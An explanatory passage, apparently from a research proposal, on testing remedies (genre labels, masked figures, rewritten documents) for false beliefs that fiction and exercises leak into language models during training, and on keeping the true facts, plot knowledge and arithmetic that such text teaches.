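A developer could test each remedy with the same design by repeating the training with a genre label, masked figures or rewritten documents and comparing the leakage. Labels should be tested at several learning rates, given what Sutradhar and Roger found. Some stories should also have their title and opening page removed, because many chapters reach a model without them in pretraining. Each version needs more than one training run, because chance differences between runs could otherwise be mistaken for an effect.

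### What a model should still learn from examples and novels

A remedy could score well on leakage by making a model ignore examples and stories, but the model would then miss useful things that such text teaches. The calculation exercises that Li and Liu used taught their model some arithmetic, and the novels in Roland and So's experiment made a model better at predicting what people say and want. Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs improved Claude's behaviour, although nobody presented the events as real. If training gave such text very little weight, these benefits might shrink along with the false beliefs.

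Made-up text also contains facts. A novel set during Napoleon's invasion of Russia mentions real battles and rivers, and a chemistry exercise about an imaginary laboratory uses the real boiling point of ethanol. If a label covers the whole document, a model that learned to discount labeled text would also lose the true details, some of which may appear in few other places. Masking and rewriting can in principle treat true and invented details differently, if there is a way to tell them apart.

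Some knowledge is about the fiction itself. If a user asks where Sherlock Holmes lived, the right answer is 221B Baker Street, and a model that had learned too little from the stories could not give it.

A developer could put a few obscure but true facts into each story and exercise, then test whether the model learns them as well as it does from plain text. The test could also include questions about the plots and new arithmetic problems, to check that the model still learns the stories and the arithmetic.
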